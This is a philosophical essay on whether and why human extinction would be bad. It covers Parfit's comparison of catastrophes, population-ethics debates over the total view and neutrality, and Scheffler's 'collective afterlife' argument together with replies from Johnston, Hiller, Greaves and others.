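# Non-consequentialist reasons to fear human extinction: Scheffler, Ord and their critics

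## Why look for reasons beyond the number of future lives?

Moral philosophers who study human extinction ask whether it would be bad, and if so, why. The best-known answer is that it would prevent all future lives, which could be very numerous and good. But many people find extinction terrible even though they see no reason to create happy people just to have more of them. Philosophers such as Samuel Scheffler of New York University and Toby Ord of Oxford have therefore offered further reasons, which range from what we already love and value to what we owe the past.

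Much of the modern discussion goes back to the closing pages of *Reasons and Persons*, where Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people now alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nobody disputes that each outcome is worse than the one before it, but Parfit asked which difference is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between that war and the one that kills everyone was very much greater. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilization is only a few thousand years old, so the survivors of the smaller war could still have nearly all of human history ahead of them.

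A count of deaths cannot support Parfit's ranking, because the first step kills ninety-nine times as many people as the second. Mogensen (2023) adds in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that even if humanity goes on, billions of people will die, many of them horribly and too soon. The difference is that others will survive them, and it is not obvious why that should matter so much.

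Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked members of the public a version of Parfit's question. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", left the cause of death open, and reduced the death toll of the lesser disaster to 80% to make recovery more believable. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last, 83% of the British control group, then judged which difference between outcomes was greater. Four other groups read altered versions. The table gives the share who judged the difference between 80% and 100% to be greater.

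| What 80% or 100% suffer | UK sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| People die (control) | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

All the differences from the control group were statistically significant except the one for the sterility condition in the American sample. Among Oxford students, 37% of the control group agreed with Parfit. Of the 28 people who named existential risk as their most important cause, 24 agreed with him without any prompting.

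Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and overlook the future. That is probably part of the explanation, but half of the British group and three-fifths of the American group still disagreed with Parfit after being told to think about the long term. The utopia result is hard to interpret because participants in that group read both that future people would be much happier and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Their answers do not show which of these two losses moved them.

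In another of the team's surveys, 78% of 183 Americans called human extinction bad. The same people averaged 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint, when asked whether a happy person coming into existence makes the world better. Their answers to the two questions correlated only weakly (r = 0.22). *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports newer American data. The reasons people endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad were the loss of all human progress, a failed duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. On average, people thought extinction would be bad even if it involved no suffering.

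### The total view

The simplest defence of Parfit's ranking is the total view, on which an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, so each added happy life makes the world better. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes on existential risk, has given 10¹⁶ lives of normal length as a conservative figure for humanity's potential. Suppose a policy raises the risk of extinction by 0.00001 percentage points, or one chance in ten million. The expected loss is then a billion lives (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁹). On the total view, even if the policy also saved a million people from an early death, this would not come close to making up for the risk.

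Critics object more to the assumptions behind the multiplication than to the multiplication itself. Adding up well-being in this way also leads to what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. If ten billion people have excellent lives, each worth 100 units of well-being, the total is one trillion units. If two trillion people have lives barely worth living, each worth one unit, the total is twice as high, so the total view ranks their world as better. Parfit could not accept this, and he spent much of the book looking unsuccessfully for a theory that avoids it and has no equally bad results.

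### Neutrality about new people

A more everyday doubt is whether adding a single life makes the world better. In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) considers how we value road safety. Someone saved from an early death by safer roads may go on to have descendants whose combined well-being far exceeds that of the person saved. Economists almost never count the descendants' well-being when they value road safety. Broome attributes this omission to what he calls the intuition of neutrality, which he expresses with Jan Narveson's slogan, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". According to this intuition, adding a person with a worthwhile life makes the world neither better nor worse, apart from effects on others.

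Most people are not neutral about creating miserable lives, however. They believe that a couple who know their child would have a life of unrelieved suffering have a strong reason not to conceive it, but that a couple have no duty to conceive a child who would be happy. Philosophers call this pair of beliefs the procreation asymmetry.

Broome shares the intuition of neutrality but argues that it is false, at least as a claim about which outcomes are better. "Neutral" cannot mean "equally good". If a world with an extra woman at wellbeing level 40 and a world with her at level 65 were both exactly as good as the world without her, they would be exactly as good as each other, but the second is better for her and worse for nobody. A defender of neutrality therefore has to say that the worlds with and without her are hard to compare: neither is better, but they are not exactly equal either. Suppose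 that any life between 30 and 70 counts as a neutral addition, and that three worlds differ only in the lives of one man and one woman.

| World | Man's well-being | Woman's well-being |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | she never exists |
| B | 80 | 40 |
| C | 70 | 65 |

B is A with a neutral addition, so B is not worse than A. C is better than B, because the man loses 10, the woman gains 25, and the two end up more nearly equal. So C is not worse than A either. If it were, B would also be worse than A, since B is worse than C. But moving from A to C harms the man and makes an addition that is supposed to be neutral, and a bad change plus a neutral one ought to make things worse. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", since it can cancel real harms and real benefits. His example is global warming, which will kill huge numbers of people and also change the size of the population. If neutrality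 is greedy, the overall effect of global warming may be neither good nor bad. Extinction looks like the extreme case, since no event changes the future population more. The same reasoning could imply that killing everyone alive is no worse than survival.

Johann Frick, in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), defends neutrality with an analogy to promises. Someone who has made a promise has a reason to keep it, but nobody has a reason to make promises so that the world will contain more kept ones. Frick argues that well-being matters in the same conditional way. If a person exists, it matters that their life goes well, but this gives us no reason to create people so that more lives will go well. The analogy also fits the asymmetry, because creating someone who is bound to be miserable is like making a promise you know you will break.

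On this view, the woman's extra 25 units count when we compare B with C, because she exists in both, but they give no reason to prefer C to A, where she doesn't exist. Someone who thinks this way can refuse to chain the comparisons together as Broome does. The drawback is that the ranking of two worlds then depends on which others are under consideration. Parfit had already considered a similar move. He allowed that what a person ought to do may depend on their other options, but denied that the goodness of two outcomes could depend on a third that never happens. Broome reaches a similar position. He gives up neutrality about goodness but thinks it may survive as a belief about responsibility. A couple could make the world better by having a child and still do nothing wrong by not having one.

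Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, question the road-safety evidence, which Frick also uses. If planners were neutral about happy descendants but not about miserable ones, they ought to count the small share of miserable descendants against safer roads, but none of them do. Beard and Kaczmarek think it more likely that planners leave out descendants because we know too little about these distant people to put any value on them. Their point is awkward for anyone who holds the asymmetry and fears extinction. Any long future will contain some wretched lives. If those count against it and the happy lives count for nothing, the asymmetry removes one reason for wanting humanity to continue and, taken by itself, makes extinction look like an improvement.

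### What contractualism leaves

Perhaps it was a mistake to begin by ranking outcomes. T. M. Scanlon's contractualism starts instead from what people can justify to one another. On this view, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that no one could reasonably reject. Scanlon lets individuals object to a principle only on their own behalf, and they may not appeal to impersonal values, such as the value of art's existence.

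Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), uses this theory to assess four reasons extinction might be wrong. It would prevent a vast number of lives, it would end rational life and civilization, it could bring suffering or early death to existing people, and it could cause them psychological trauma. She accepts only the last two. The loss of rational life and civilization is impersonal, so it gives nobody a personal complaint. A principle that permits us not to create someone does not burden that person, because if we follow it they never exist. She adds that if possible people could object to not being created, almost anything we do would be wrong, since even everyday acts affect who comes to exist.

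Beard and Kaczmarek reply that she has counted burdens and left out benefits. They draw on a posthumous paper by Parfit, which argues that existence can be good for a person without being better for them than never existing. If we let humanity die out, we choose an outcome that is not good for certain people over one that would have been good for them, and on this view that gives them a claim. Beard and Kaczmarek also argue that a person can have an interest in whether they come into existence, since we would surely wrong a child by creating it for a life of agony. Recognising the claims of possible people need not paralyse us, because those claims could carry less weight than the claims of people who will exist anyway.

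The example of the child in agony is the weak point in Beard and Kaczmarek's reply. That child exists in the outcome we choose and can complain about it, whereas the happy child we fail to create exists only in the outcome we did not choose. Finneron-Burns disputes that the happy child can have a complaint, and Beard and Kaczmarek concede that none of their arguments would force a contractualist to change sides. Their reply shows that contractualism can include the unborn if its defenders want it to. But it offers little to anyone who shares the intuition of neutrality, because it again rests the case against extinction on the good of lives that have not begun.

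### Glover's drug

Jonathan Glover, in *Causing Death and Saving Lives* (1977), described a case in which nothing on Finneron-Burns's short list applies. Suppose a drug would make everyone who took it infertile, but so content that they would not mind having no children. Everyone now alive takes it and lives out a happy life as part of the last generation. Nobody dies early, suffers or despairs at the prospect. In Scheffler's infertility scenario, by contrast, people know that humanity is ending, and they mind. If the only wrongs in extinction are wrongs to existing people, it is hard to find anything to object to in Glover's case. Glover thought that taking the drug would be wrong, and many readers agree.

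Some philosophers would give up that reaction. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, accepts that, other things equal, extinction makes things neither better nor worse, and holds that what matters is doing the best we can for each person who does or ever will exist. This position is consistent, and the drug example does not refute it. But anyone who would refuse the drug, and who also doubts that we have reason to create happy people just to increase their number, needs another explanation for refusing.

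Such an account need not give up consequentialism, the theory that we ought to bring about the best outcome. As Mogensen points out, a theory can say which outcomes are better without claiming that nothing else bears on what we should do. Parfit expected two very different groups to support his ranking. Classical utilitarians care about the sum of happiness. The other group sees little value in that sum and cares about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, whose highest achievements probably lie in future centuries. Members of this second group reject the total view, but they would still turn down Glover's drug because the resulting history would be much worse. A person who turned it down out of love for humanity, or out of loyalty to earlier generations who had worked for a future they would not see, would have a non-consequentialist reason, one that does not consist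 only in bringing about the best overall outcome. Frick's positive proposal, that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, could support either kind of refusal, depending on whether we should promote such value or respect it.

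## Would our lives lose their point if humanity were about to end?

In Glover's example, the last generation takes a drug so that it will not mind being the last. Scheffler (2012) started from how much the rest of us would mind. He did so in *The Afterlife*, two lectures at Berkeley that became the core of *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), which also contains comments by Susan Wolf, Harry Frankfurt, Seana Shiffrin and Niko Kolodny. Scheffler does not believe that anyone survives death. He uses "collective afterlife" to mean the continued life of other people after one's own death. He claims that we care about it for its own sake, and that many other things would stop mattering to us if we lost confidence in it.

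### The asteroid

In Scheffler's doomsday scenario, you know that you will live a normal life span but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler thinks few of us would be indifferent to this just because we would already be dead. He concludes that we care about more than our own experiences, since we would never experience the collision. The thought of it would distress us now, but only because the collision matters to us. He also doubts that many people would weigh the end of love and creativity against the end of torture and misery before deciding whether to be dismayed, which suggests to him that we do not care only about the best consequences. Finally, he thinks we would grieve for the particular people, institutions and ways of life that we treasure, because valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. He calls this the conservative side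 of valuing.

Some of these inferences are too quick. As Timmerman points out in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, a person who thinks that only experiences are good could still be horrified, because the world will contain far less good experience than they expected. Our failure to calculate whether future life would be good on balance also proves little, because we may simply assume that it would be. Scheffler mentions this possibility in a footnote and finds it implausible, but he does not argue against it. Michael Cholbi, in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality* (2015), also thinks that Scheffler ties our dependence on future people too closely to these features of our values. We would expect people with non-consequentialist reasons to be dismayed by the asteroid, but we would expect the same of many consequentialists.

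Shiffrin, in *Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?*, questions the conservative part of Scheffler's account. Some good things ought to end, and people can accept that later generations will value different things. She thinks doomsday is dispiriting because valuable things would disappear for no reason or for a bad one, and the whole practice of valuing and acting on reasons would go with them. She would be less troubled if another rational species followed us and understood what we had valued and why. Scheffler allows that such a species might be some consolation, but doubts we would find it as good as the survival of our own.

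### A world without births

Scheffler is more interested in how the news would affect our motivation. Cancer research may take decades to produce a cure, and under doomsday conditions even an immediate cure would help people only briefly. Researchers might well lose heart, as people do when they know they cannot reach a goal. Scheffler is surprised that researchers now work cheerfully towards a cure they do not expect to live to see. The prospect of everyone else's death would discourage them in a way that the prospect of their own does not.

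The asteroid also kills everyone we love, though, and horror at their early deaths could account for much of our reaction. To remove this factor Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992). In James's 2021 nobody has given birth for more than twenty-five years. Nobody has to die early, but humanity will end when the youngest people die. Suicides increase and people grow listless, and the British government opens "national porn shops" because they are losing interest even in sex. Scheffler doesn't insist on the details, but he finds the general picture of apathy and despair plausible. He thinks that several kinds of activity would lose some or all of their appeal:

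- projects with distant goals, such as cancer research or making buildings safer in earthquakes
- creative and scholarly work done with a future audience in mind
- traditions, which exist partly to hand something on
- efforts to help a nation or community survive and flourish
- perhaps even reading, music, the enjoyment of nature, food and sex

He is least sure about the pleasures at the end of the list. We usually think of them as parts of a good human life, and he suggests that we may also think of a human life as having a place in a chain of generations. If so, a novel or an excellent meal might not mean the same to people who knew the chain was about to end.

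Some things would still matter. People in severe pain would want relief as much as ever. Friendship would probably remain important and might become more so, although friends usually have interests outside the friendship, and they could lose those interests. A Monopoly player who wants to put a hotel on a square already knows that doing so has no importance outside the game, so extinction can't make the aim any more pointless. But people may enjoy games as a break from things that really matter, and too few of those things might remain for games to provide a break. The collective afterlife would also still matter to people, since otherwise its loss would not distress them.

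Scheffler predicts, in what he calls the afterlife conjecture, that people in the infertility scenario would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them. He contrasts this reaction with how calmly we accept that everyone now alive will soon be dead. The infertility scenario differs only in that nobody new will be born. Scheffler infers that, in certain respects, the birth of strangers matters more to us than our own survival and that of the people we love.

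### Other explanations for the despair

Perhaps the shock explains the difference. We grow up knowing that we will die, whereas most people in the infertility scenario expected humanity to continue and then learned it would not. Scheffler replies that people who had always known they were the last generation would probably lack confidence in their activities from the start. He may be right, but he is using a second conjecture to support the first.

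The youngest people would also have nobody to look after them in old age. They might then do less for their elders, who might do less for theirs, until everyone was worse off. Scheffler asks us to imagine that well-programmed robots will provide the care, and he finds it incredible that people would then face the end of humanity calmly. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, observes that in James's novel people hoard goods for their old age, which helps cause the breakdown. In Alfonso Cuarón's film of the book, the factions keep fighting after a child is born. So some of the misery in the story has little to do with the loss of future generations, and Scheffler can't treat all of it as support for his view.

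Wolf and Frankfurt accept more of the psychology but dispute what Scheffler says about the limits of our egoism. If extinction would wreck my ability to value my life, I have a self-regarding reason to hope it does not happen. Scheffler answers that the word "egoism" matters little. His point is mainly that we depend on future people much more than we realise, and only in part that we are more altruistic than we thought. He says he would rather die sooner and have humanity survive than live longer as the only person on earth, but he admits that this is largely because a solitary life would seem worthless to him. Kolodny suggested a better test, a choice between living to old age, with humanity perishing when you die, and dying sooner so that humanity can survive. Anyone who would still choose to die sooner is not just avoiding loneliness. In his commentary Kolodny maintains that most of us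 would see stronger reasons to choose humanity's survival, though he also suggests that this concern may ultimately be egoistic.

It matters which of them is right, because self-interest gives no reason to care about people we could harm without harming ourselves. The philosopher Mark Johnston, reviewing the book in *Boston Review*, notes that a person might need humanity to last only a few generations after their death. From a purely self-regarding point of view, terrible global warming after that would be acceptable.

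### Do strangers matter more to us than we do?

Johnston mainly objects to Scheffler's comparison. Without the Big Bang nothing would matter to us, he argues, but nobody thinks it matters more to us than our friends do. It is only a background condition for the things we care about. Scheffler had anticipated a similar objection: if a mineral deficiency made us lose interest in life, we would not conclude that the mineral was more important than our survival. He replies that we care about the continuation of humanity in its own right. Its approaching end would also strike us as a reason why other things mattered less, whereas the deficiency would merely cause us to lose interest.

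That is a fair answer to the charge that Scheffler has confused causes with reasons, but it doesn't show how much we care about future strangers for their own sake. Johnston thinks Scheffler's scenarios can't settle this because they depict extinction vividly and ordinary death only in the abstract. Suppose instead that everyone you care about is in a prison that will be bombed in an hour. If you save them, a device will wipe out humanity after they have all died natural deaths. This test is imperfect too, because future people would vastly outnumber your friends and a little general benevolence could decide your choice. When Johnston evens up the numbers by making your loved ones half of humanity, he no longer knows what he would choose. He also offers another explanation of our calm about death. We have always loved people as mortals, but we don't think of the human species as having a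 familiar life span, so its end shocks us in a different way.

Hiller finds a more basic flaw. James's characters face two losses at once, because they will die and nobody will come after them. Hiller compares them to a traveller crossing a desert without water who has a dozen apples and a dozen oranges, where either kind of fruit is enough to survive on.

| Fruit the traveller can eat | Value to the traveller |
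|---|---|
| Apples and oranges | 110 |
| Oranges only | 100 |
| Apples only | 100 |
| Neither | 0 |

If the apples go bad, the traveller loses 10. If the oranges then go bad too, the traveller loses another 100. These figures would be reversed if the oranges had gone bad first, so it would be a mistake to conclude that oranges are worth ten times as much as apples. Scheffler may be making the same mistake. We have already lost the prospect of living indefinitely, so losing future generations too would leave us with nothing. Hiller would ask people who expected both losses whether they would rather have their own generation live on indefinitely or have new generations replace it. He suspects that most would choose to live on.

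Scheffler nearly grants this himself. He allows that a person may need confidence in only one kind of afterlife, personal or collective, to go on finding things worthwhile. This is the same pattern as the apples and oranges. He could reply that living for ever would be a poor substitute, since he argues later in the book that love, achievement and much else have value for us only because our lives are finite. Kolodny doubts this, because immortal people could still face danger, loss and a scarcity of things other than time.

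I think Hiller's objection defeats the claim that strangers matter more to us than our own survival. But Scheffler needs only a weaker claim to explain why we fear extinction. We are in fact mortal, so it would be enough if mortal people lost a great deal when nobody came after them.

### What people would actually do

The afterlife conjecture is a psychological claim that no published experiment appears to have tested directly. Scheffler calls his view speculation, and by "we" he means himself and anyone who shares his attitudes. Schubert and colleagues asked the public about sterility, but their question measured how bad people judged extinction to be, not whether they would lose interest in their work. More recent surveys do raise doubts about how widely people share Scheffler's dismay. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction within the next hundred years, 25% of one American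 sample and 21% of a Chinese sample called it neither good nor bad.

Scheffler also worried that belief in a personal afterlife might reconcile people too easily to the end of life on earth. In one of the experiments PsyPost describes, with 80 participants, strong believers in the soul were less likely to agree with an article predicting the end of the world if they had first answered questions about symbolic immortality, the idea of living on through what one leaves behind. This is only indirect evidence about Scheffler's worry, since people can agree that the world will end without being content that it will.

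The evidence from behaviour is also mixed. Hiller cites a large literature in which people heavily discount benefits to future generations, and our record on climate change suggests the same. But psychologists since Erik Erikson have studied "generativity", a concern for later generations that tends to develop as people age. Neither body of work shows how people would feel if there were going to be no later generations.

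### Would despair be justified?

Even if the conjecture is true, people in an infertile world might be making a mistake. Scheffler therefore distinguishes three claims. The attitudinal dependency thesis is that things matter to us only if we are confident there will be a collective afterlife. The evaluative dependency thesis is that things are really valuable only if there will in fact be one. The justificatory dependency thesis is that we have good reason to let things matter to us only if there will be one. He applies all three to many, but not all, of the things we value.

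The afterlife conjecture directly supports only the attitudinal thesis. To show that we tacitly accept the other two theses as well, Scheffler imagines a pill that would make people in the infertile world believe, falsely, that humanity will continue, so that their activities would matter to them again. Before taking it, they would not think the pill could make those activities worthwhile, and they would much rather have humanity's future restored. Scheffler accepts that we could be wrong about those two theses. He thinks cancer research really would lose its value, but he is less certain about a historian who gives up a study of Bulgarian military history.

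Frankfurt, in *How the Afterlife Matters*, holds that we value music, friendship and creative activity partly for their own sake, so painting and writing novels would still be important. Wolf argues that people could still find worth in comforting and caring for one another. The very last survivors might be desperately lonely, but that would show a need for company rather than for successors.

Timmerman illustrates this with an artist, Alice, who is carving an ice sculpture for a one-evening exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and nobody may photograph it or discuss it afterwards. Halfway through, Alice learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will see the same sculpture and enjoy it just as much, so it is hard to see why her work would now be worth less. Scheffler could reply that the tradition of sculpture will end, but Alice never expected to contribute to it.

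Timmerman accepts that other projects would lose value and asks whether people could make up the loss. Suppose a young cancer researcher expected her life to have a total value of *n*. Extinction would make her research worth less, but she would be no worse off overall if new projects brought the total back to *n* or more. She could work to relieve global poverty or help people struggling with the news. Most people's jobs already serve the living, and nobody would have to save resources for later generations. Timmerman limits the argument to cases in which most people have many years left and the population starts at its present size, because there would be fewer such projects as people died.

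He still thinks sorrow would be fitting. Many people have built their plans and their sense of who they are around having children, and they would have reason to grieve even if they went on to live equally good lives. He adds that the world would turn out much less good than we had reason to expect, and compares this to learning that a black hole will destroy a distant planet just before happy, intelligent beings evolve there. Anyone who accepts the intuition of neutrality can agree about the would-be parents, but can less easily agree about the planet, because the sorrow there seems to be for good lives that will never begin.

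### The last generation and Alvy Singer

Johnston argues that Scheffler's view threatens to make every human life worthless. Scheffler says that we need humanity to have a future, but Johnston doubts that just any future would be enough. He would be as demoralised by the prospect of our descendants being only warring mafia families or docile food for aliens as he would be by extinction. So Scheffler's view seems to lead to a stronger one, that our lives can be valuable only if some later people also live valuable lives.

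Suppose there will be *T* generations in all. Nobody comes after generation *T*, so on the stronger view its members cannot live valuable lives. Generation *T* − 1 has only generation *T* after it, so its members can't either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier generation. Since humanity will certainly end one day, the stronger view implies that nobody has ever lived a valuable life. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, in which each round of investors depends on the next.

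Scheffler can avoid the regress by keeping to the weaker view. If each generation needs only that people exist for ten generations after it, only the last ten generations lack what they need. But then he has to say that a long future of worthless lives would be enough, and in his reply to the commentators he allows that thoroughly depraved successors might not be. Alternatively, he can deny that the last generation's lives would be worthless, since he already makes exceptions for friendship and relief from pain. Johnston gives this second answer, and adds the joys of eating, conversation, music, play and making love, which need no future to justify them. This answer is more convincing, but the more value Scheffler allows the last generation, the weaker his claim that extinction would take the point out of our lives.

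In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. His doctor tells him that this won't happen for billions of years. Scheffler admits that Alvy might have a point if the end were due soon after his own lifetime, which raises the puzzle of why the date should matter so much. He suggests that we need humanity to last for a healthy and indefinitely long time after us, and that we don't know how to fit billions of years into our thinking about what matters. He later conceded that he had no solution to the puzzle. Wolf concludes instead that if a distant end gives Alvy no reason to neglect his homework, a nearer one should not stop us from creating beautiful things, learning and helping each other.

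The date of humanity's end matters for cancer research, because a cure that helps patients for a million years does far more good than one that helps them for fifty. Scheffler has no similar explanation of why a near end should trouble the historian or the painter, though he has suggested why a distant one does not.

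## Which attachments give us reasons to want humanity to continue, and for how long?

Scheffler's afterlife conjecture was a prediction about how people would feel if humanity were dying out. In his later book *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he asks what reasons we have to want humanity to go on.

Philosophers usually treat this as a question about moral duty, asking how much we owe to future people and which possible populations would be best. Scheffler complains that this makes concern for the future look like a matter of obligation, with sympathy as its only motive. In *Meaning and Value Across the Generations* (2021), he also worries that a sense of obligation may be too weak to make enough people deal with problems such as climate change and nuclear proliferation.

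Scheffler describes four other kinds of reason, which he calls attachment-based because they come from what we already love and value. Reasons of interest come from the argument of his earlier book. If much of what we do has value only because people will live after us, it is in our interest that they do. As Meijers and Wolters (2020) explain in their review of the book, long-term projects let people take part in something larger, such as medical research, and add to a culture that others will inherit. In Scheffler's example, a philosopher does not want to be "a solipsistic scribbler labouring at a private diary".

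The end of humanity would also shock and sadden us for reasons unrelated to our unfinished projects. Scheffler takes this as a sign that we love humanity, and this love gives us further reasons to want the chain of generations to continue in good conditions, just as loving a person makes us distressed at the thought of harm to them.

Reasons of valuation come from our attachment to other things. Singing, friendship, family celebrations, jokes and acts of kindness all need people. Scheffler writes that "the future of humanity is the future of value", because extinction would end these things, the creation of new things of value, and valuing itself.

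Reasons of reciprocity are the most surprising of the four, because future people cannot do anything for us. Scheffler replies that we still depend on them, because many of our activities are valuable only if they will exist, and the prospect of their never existing would distress us. They in turn depend on us for the conditions they will live in. He thinks people who respond to ordinary give-and-take will also respond to this mutual dependence.

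### The disposition to conserve

All four kinds of reason rest on what Scheffler calls a conservative disposition, which has nothing to do with conservative politics. He distinguishes valuing a thing from merely believing it is valuable. Most of us believe antique rugs are valuable without caring about any particular one. But if a rug has been in your family for generations, you will be upset if moths ruin it, and you will see reasons to look after it that you don't have for other rugs.

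We can only be attached in this way to something that exists or has existed. Nobody can value an unwritten novel or an unconceived child as they value a novel they have read or a child they have raised. Scheffler concludes that such attachments still give us reason to care about future generations. Humanity, music and friendship exist now, and if we want them to last, we have to want there to be people later.

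The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a similar kind of conservatism. Suppose we own something worth 5 units and can either add another thing worth 5 or destroy what we have and get something worth 10. Both options leave us with 10 units, so someone who cares only about the total will be indifferent. Cohen thought we have some reason to keep what we already have. Handfield points out in *A good exit* that stronger reasons can override this one, and that it is a reason to protect particular things, whether or not they will last long.

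A person can therefore want humanity to continue without wanting there to be more people. In *'Humanity'* (2024), Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest. Anyone who wants the forest to last has to plant new trees as old ones die, but they need not want a bigger forest. Meijers and Wolters suspect that Scheffler is still ranking outcomes, since he seems to place any world where human beings flourish above a world without them. They are probably right, but a person can accept this ranking and still reject the total view.

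### Does this justify our concern or only describe it?

The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, in her review of the book, doubts that Scheffler has answered his own question. Telling people that harm to future generations would distress them does little to explain why they should worry about those generations. They can still ask why they should love humanity, or want beautiful singing to continue after their deaths. She allows that Scheffler's account could be useful in practice, because people who learn that they already care may be more willing to act.

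Scheffler is making a claim about reasons as well as psychology. If we are right to value singing, those who value it have a reason to want it to last, just as a friend has a reason to visit you in hospital, and the friend can justify the visit without ranking outcomes. But attachment-based reasons apply only to people who have the attachment. A stranger who doesn't visit you does nothing wrong, whereas most of us think that a person who felt nothing for humanity would still be wrong to let it die out. Meijers and Wolters suspect that love of humanity is the most basic of the four reasons, and they doubt that anyone could show that it is justified without relying on moral premises.

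Greaves is more critical of reasons of interest. They are most naturally read as self-interested, because they say we need future people so that our own lives can be worthwhile. She finds it "somewhat grotesque" to give much weight to how good we feel about our lives while we cycle to work or hang out the laundry when the lives of quadrillions of people are at stake.

Scheffler rejects this reading, which he considers a common misunderstanding of *Death and the Afterlife*. He says that we have an interest in future people's survival partly because they already matter to us, and that this interest is not the only reason they matter. Greaves answers that reasons of interest then add nothing new, since reasons of love and valuation already cover the claim that future people matter *to us*, and the utilitarian account already covers the claim that they simply matter.

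The denial clears Scheffler of the charge of selfishness. A mother whose life would fall apart if her son died has an interest in his survival, but she has it because she loves him. Greaves is right, though, that this interest gives the mother no separate reason to care about her son. The interest matters more to other people, because it gives them a reason to protect the boy for her sake as well as his. Meijers and Wolters similarly argue that if justice requires us to protect one another's ability to live worthwhile lives, and extinction would badly damage that ability, then we owe it to people alive today to care for future generations. A contractualist could accept this argument, since living people would have a complaint if we failed to do so. But the argument works only if the afterlife conjecture is roughly true.

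Greaves also questions whether we live better lives because future people will exist. Perhaps a life spent helping them is only better than one spent ignoring them, given that they will exist. She thinks wanting to be needed by posterity is common but not obviously healthy.

Her own, simpler explanation is that future people matter, we are decent enough to recognise this, and so we come to love humanity and take satisfaction in work that will benefit later generations. On this reading, Scheffler's reasons all stem from broadly utilitarian facts about value. She adds that utilitarians don't have to talk about duty, since they can just say how much better the world would be with a flourishing future. She also says that most utilitarians have never thought sympathy was the only moral motive.

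This explanation depends on what "future people matter" means. Someone who accepts the intuition of neutrality can agree that we should leave future people a habitable planet without seeing any reason to make sure they exist. To explain why extinction is bad, Greaves must also claim that their existence makes the world better, which such a person doubts. She has shown how a utilitarian could account for our attachments, but not that those attachments need a utilitarian foundation.

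Meijers and Wolters fear that Scheffler's reasons are trivial compared with the badness of extinction itself. They imagine a philosopher who explains at length that people in rich countries have non-moral reasons to end global poverty. The philosopher might be correct, but those reasons would be trivial compared with the badness of poverty. Meijers and Wolters do see an advantage in having reasons that don't depend on solving the puzzles of population ethics. If we accept neutrality, their comparison is not quite fair, because poor people exist and their suffering gives us an obvious moral reason that makes the others look trivial, while painless extinction would have no such victims.

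### Contribution, attachment and reciprocity

Scheffler mostly explains our need for posterity by what we contribute to it. Several critics have replied that contributing to the lives of people around us would be enough. Timmerman's example is a cancer researcher who turns to other work. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, instead argues that much of the meaning in our lives comes from being attached to humanity's flourishing, whether or not we help bring it about.

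This is an improvement, because few people do anything that will benefit anyone two centuries from now, and a researcher can change her project more easily than she can find a substitute for something she loves. But Metz uses attachment to defend the claim that we reasonably care more about future strangers than about ourselves and our loved ones. That claim still faces Hiller's objection, and our attachment to humanity does not show that we are more attached to it than to our friends.

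The appeal to reciprocity has found less support. Greaves treats it as an addition to reasons of interest, and Meijers and Wolters find it elusive. They note that people who return favours are usually moved at least partly by moral reasons, while Scheffler presents his reasons of reciprocity as non-moral. The 2022 article *Why we need future generations* defends direct reciprocity between generations on economic grounds. It argues that because there will be future generations, people now living can maintain a forward-looking economy that preserves its capital, and in return they should guarantee that their successors have enough. The article rejects accounts of reciprocity based on meaning and value, such as Scheffler's, arguing that they cannot consistently explain why we need future people.

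Both versions differ from ordinary reciprocity because future people cannot withhold their existence from us if we treat them badly, whereas neighbours who help each other can each stop helping. Extinction raises a further difficulty. If we owe future people something in return for what their existence does for us, we can fail to give it to them only if they exist, so a generation that chose to be the last would not break this obligation to anyone.

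### What has to survive?

So far "humanity" has meant the human species, but people who want humanity to survive may want different things. In a note to his Berkeley lectures, Scheffler imagines that a new species of nonhuman persons appears just as human beings are about to vanish. If this restored our confidence in what we do, perhaps we care about the survival of persons of any kind. Or perhaps we want successors who share our values and carry on our traditions, in which case they would need to have our values but would not need to be human.

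Scheffler thinks we care about human survival as well as shared values. We want there to be human beings even though we know their cultures will change in ways we would not welcome. On his account, knowing that your friends or your nation will outlive you helps you come to terms with your own death, because you can picture the future as a place where you would still have belonged. He doubts that a nonhuman successor species would offer this comfort, though much would depend on what it was like and how its history related to ours. John Danaher, however, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), thinks that human-like persons with similar goals would be enough.

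In the 2018 book, Scheffler says that what matters to us is the continuation of "the causal and temporal chain of generations". Crocker (2021) doubts that the causal part matters so much, and argues that we would and should still care about successors who were connected to us in very unfamiliar ways. Handfield, however, thinks that some connection is essential. In his view, it would do nothing for us if an unrelated species in a remote part of the universe happened to produce the achievements we hope for from our descendants. He thinks the connection has to be cultural and need not be biological, so we should mainly fear the extinction of our culture.

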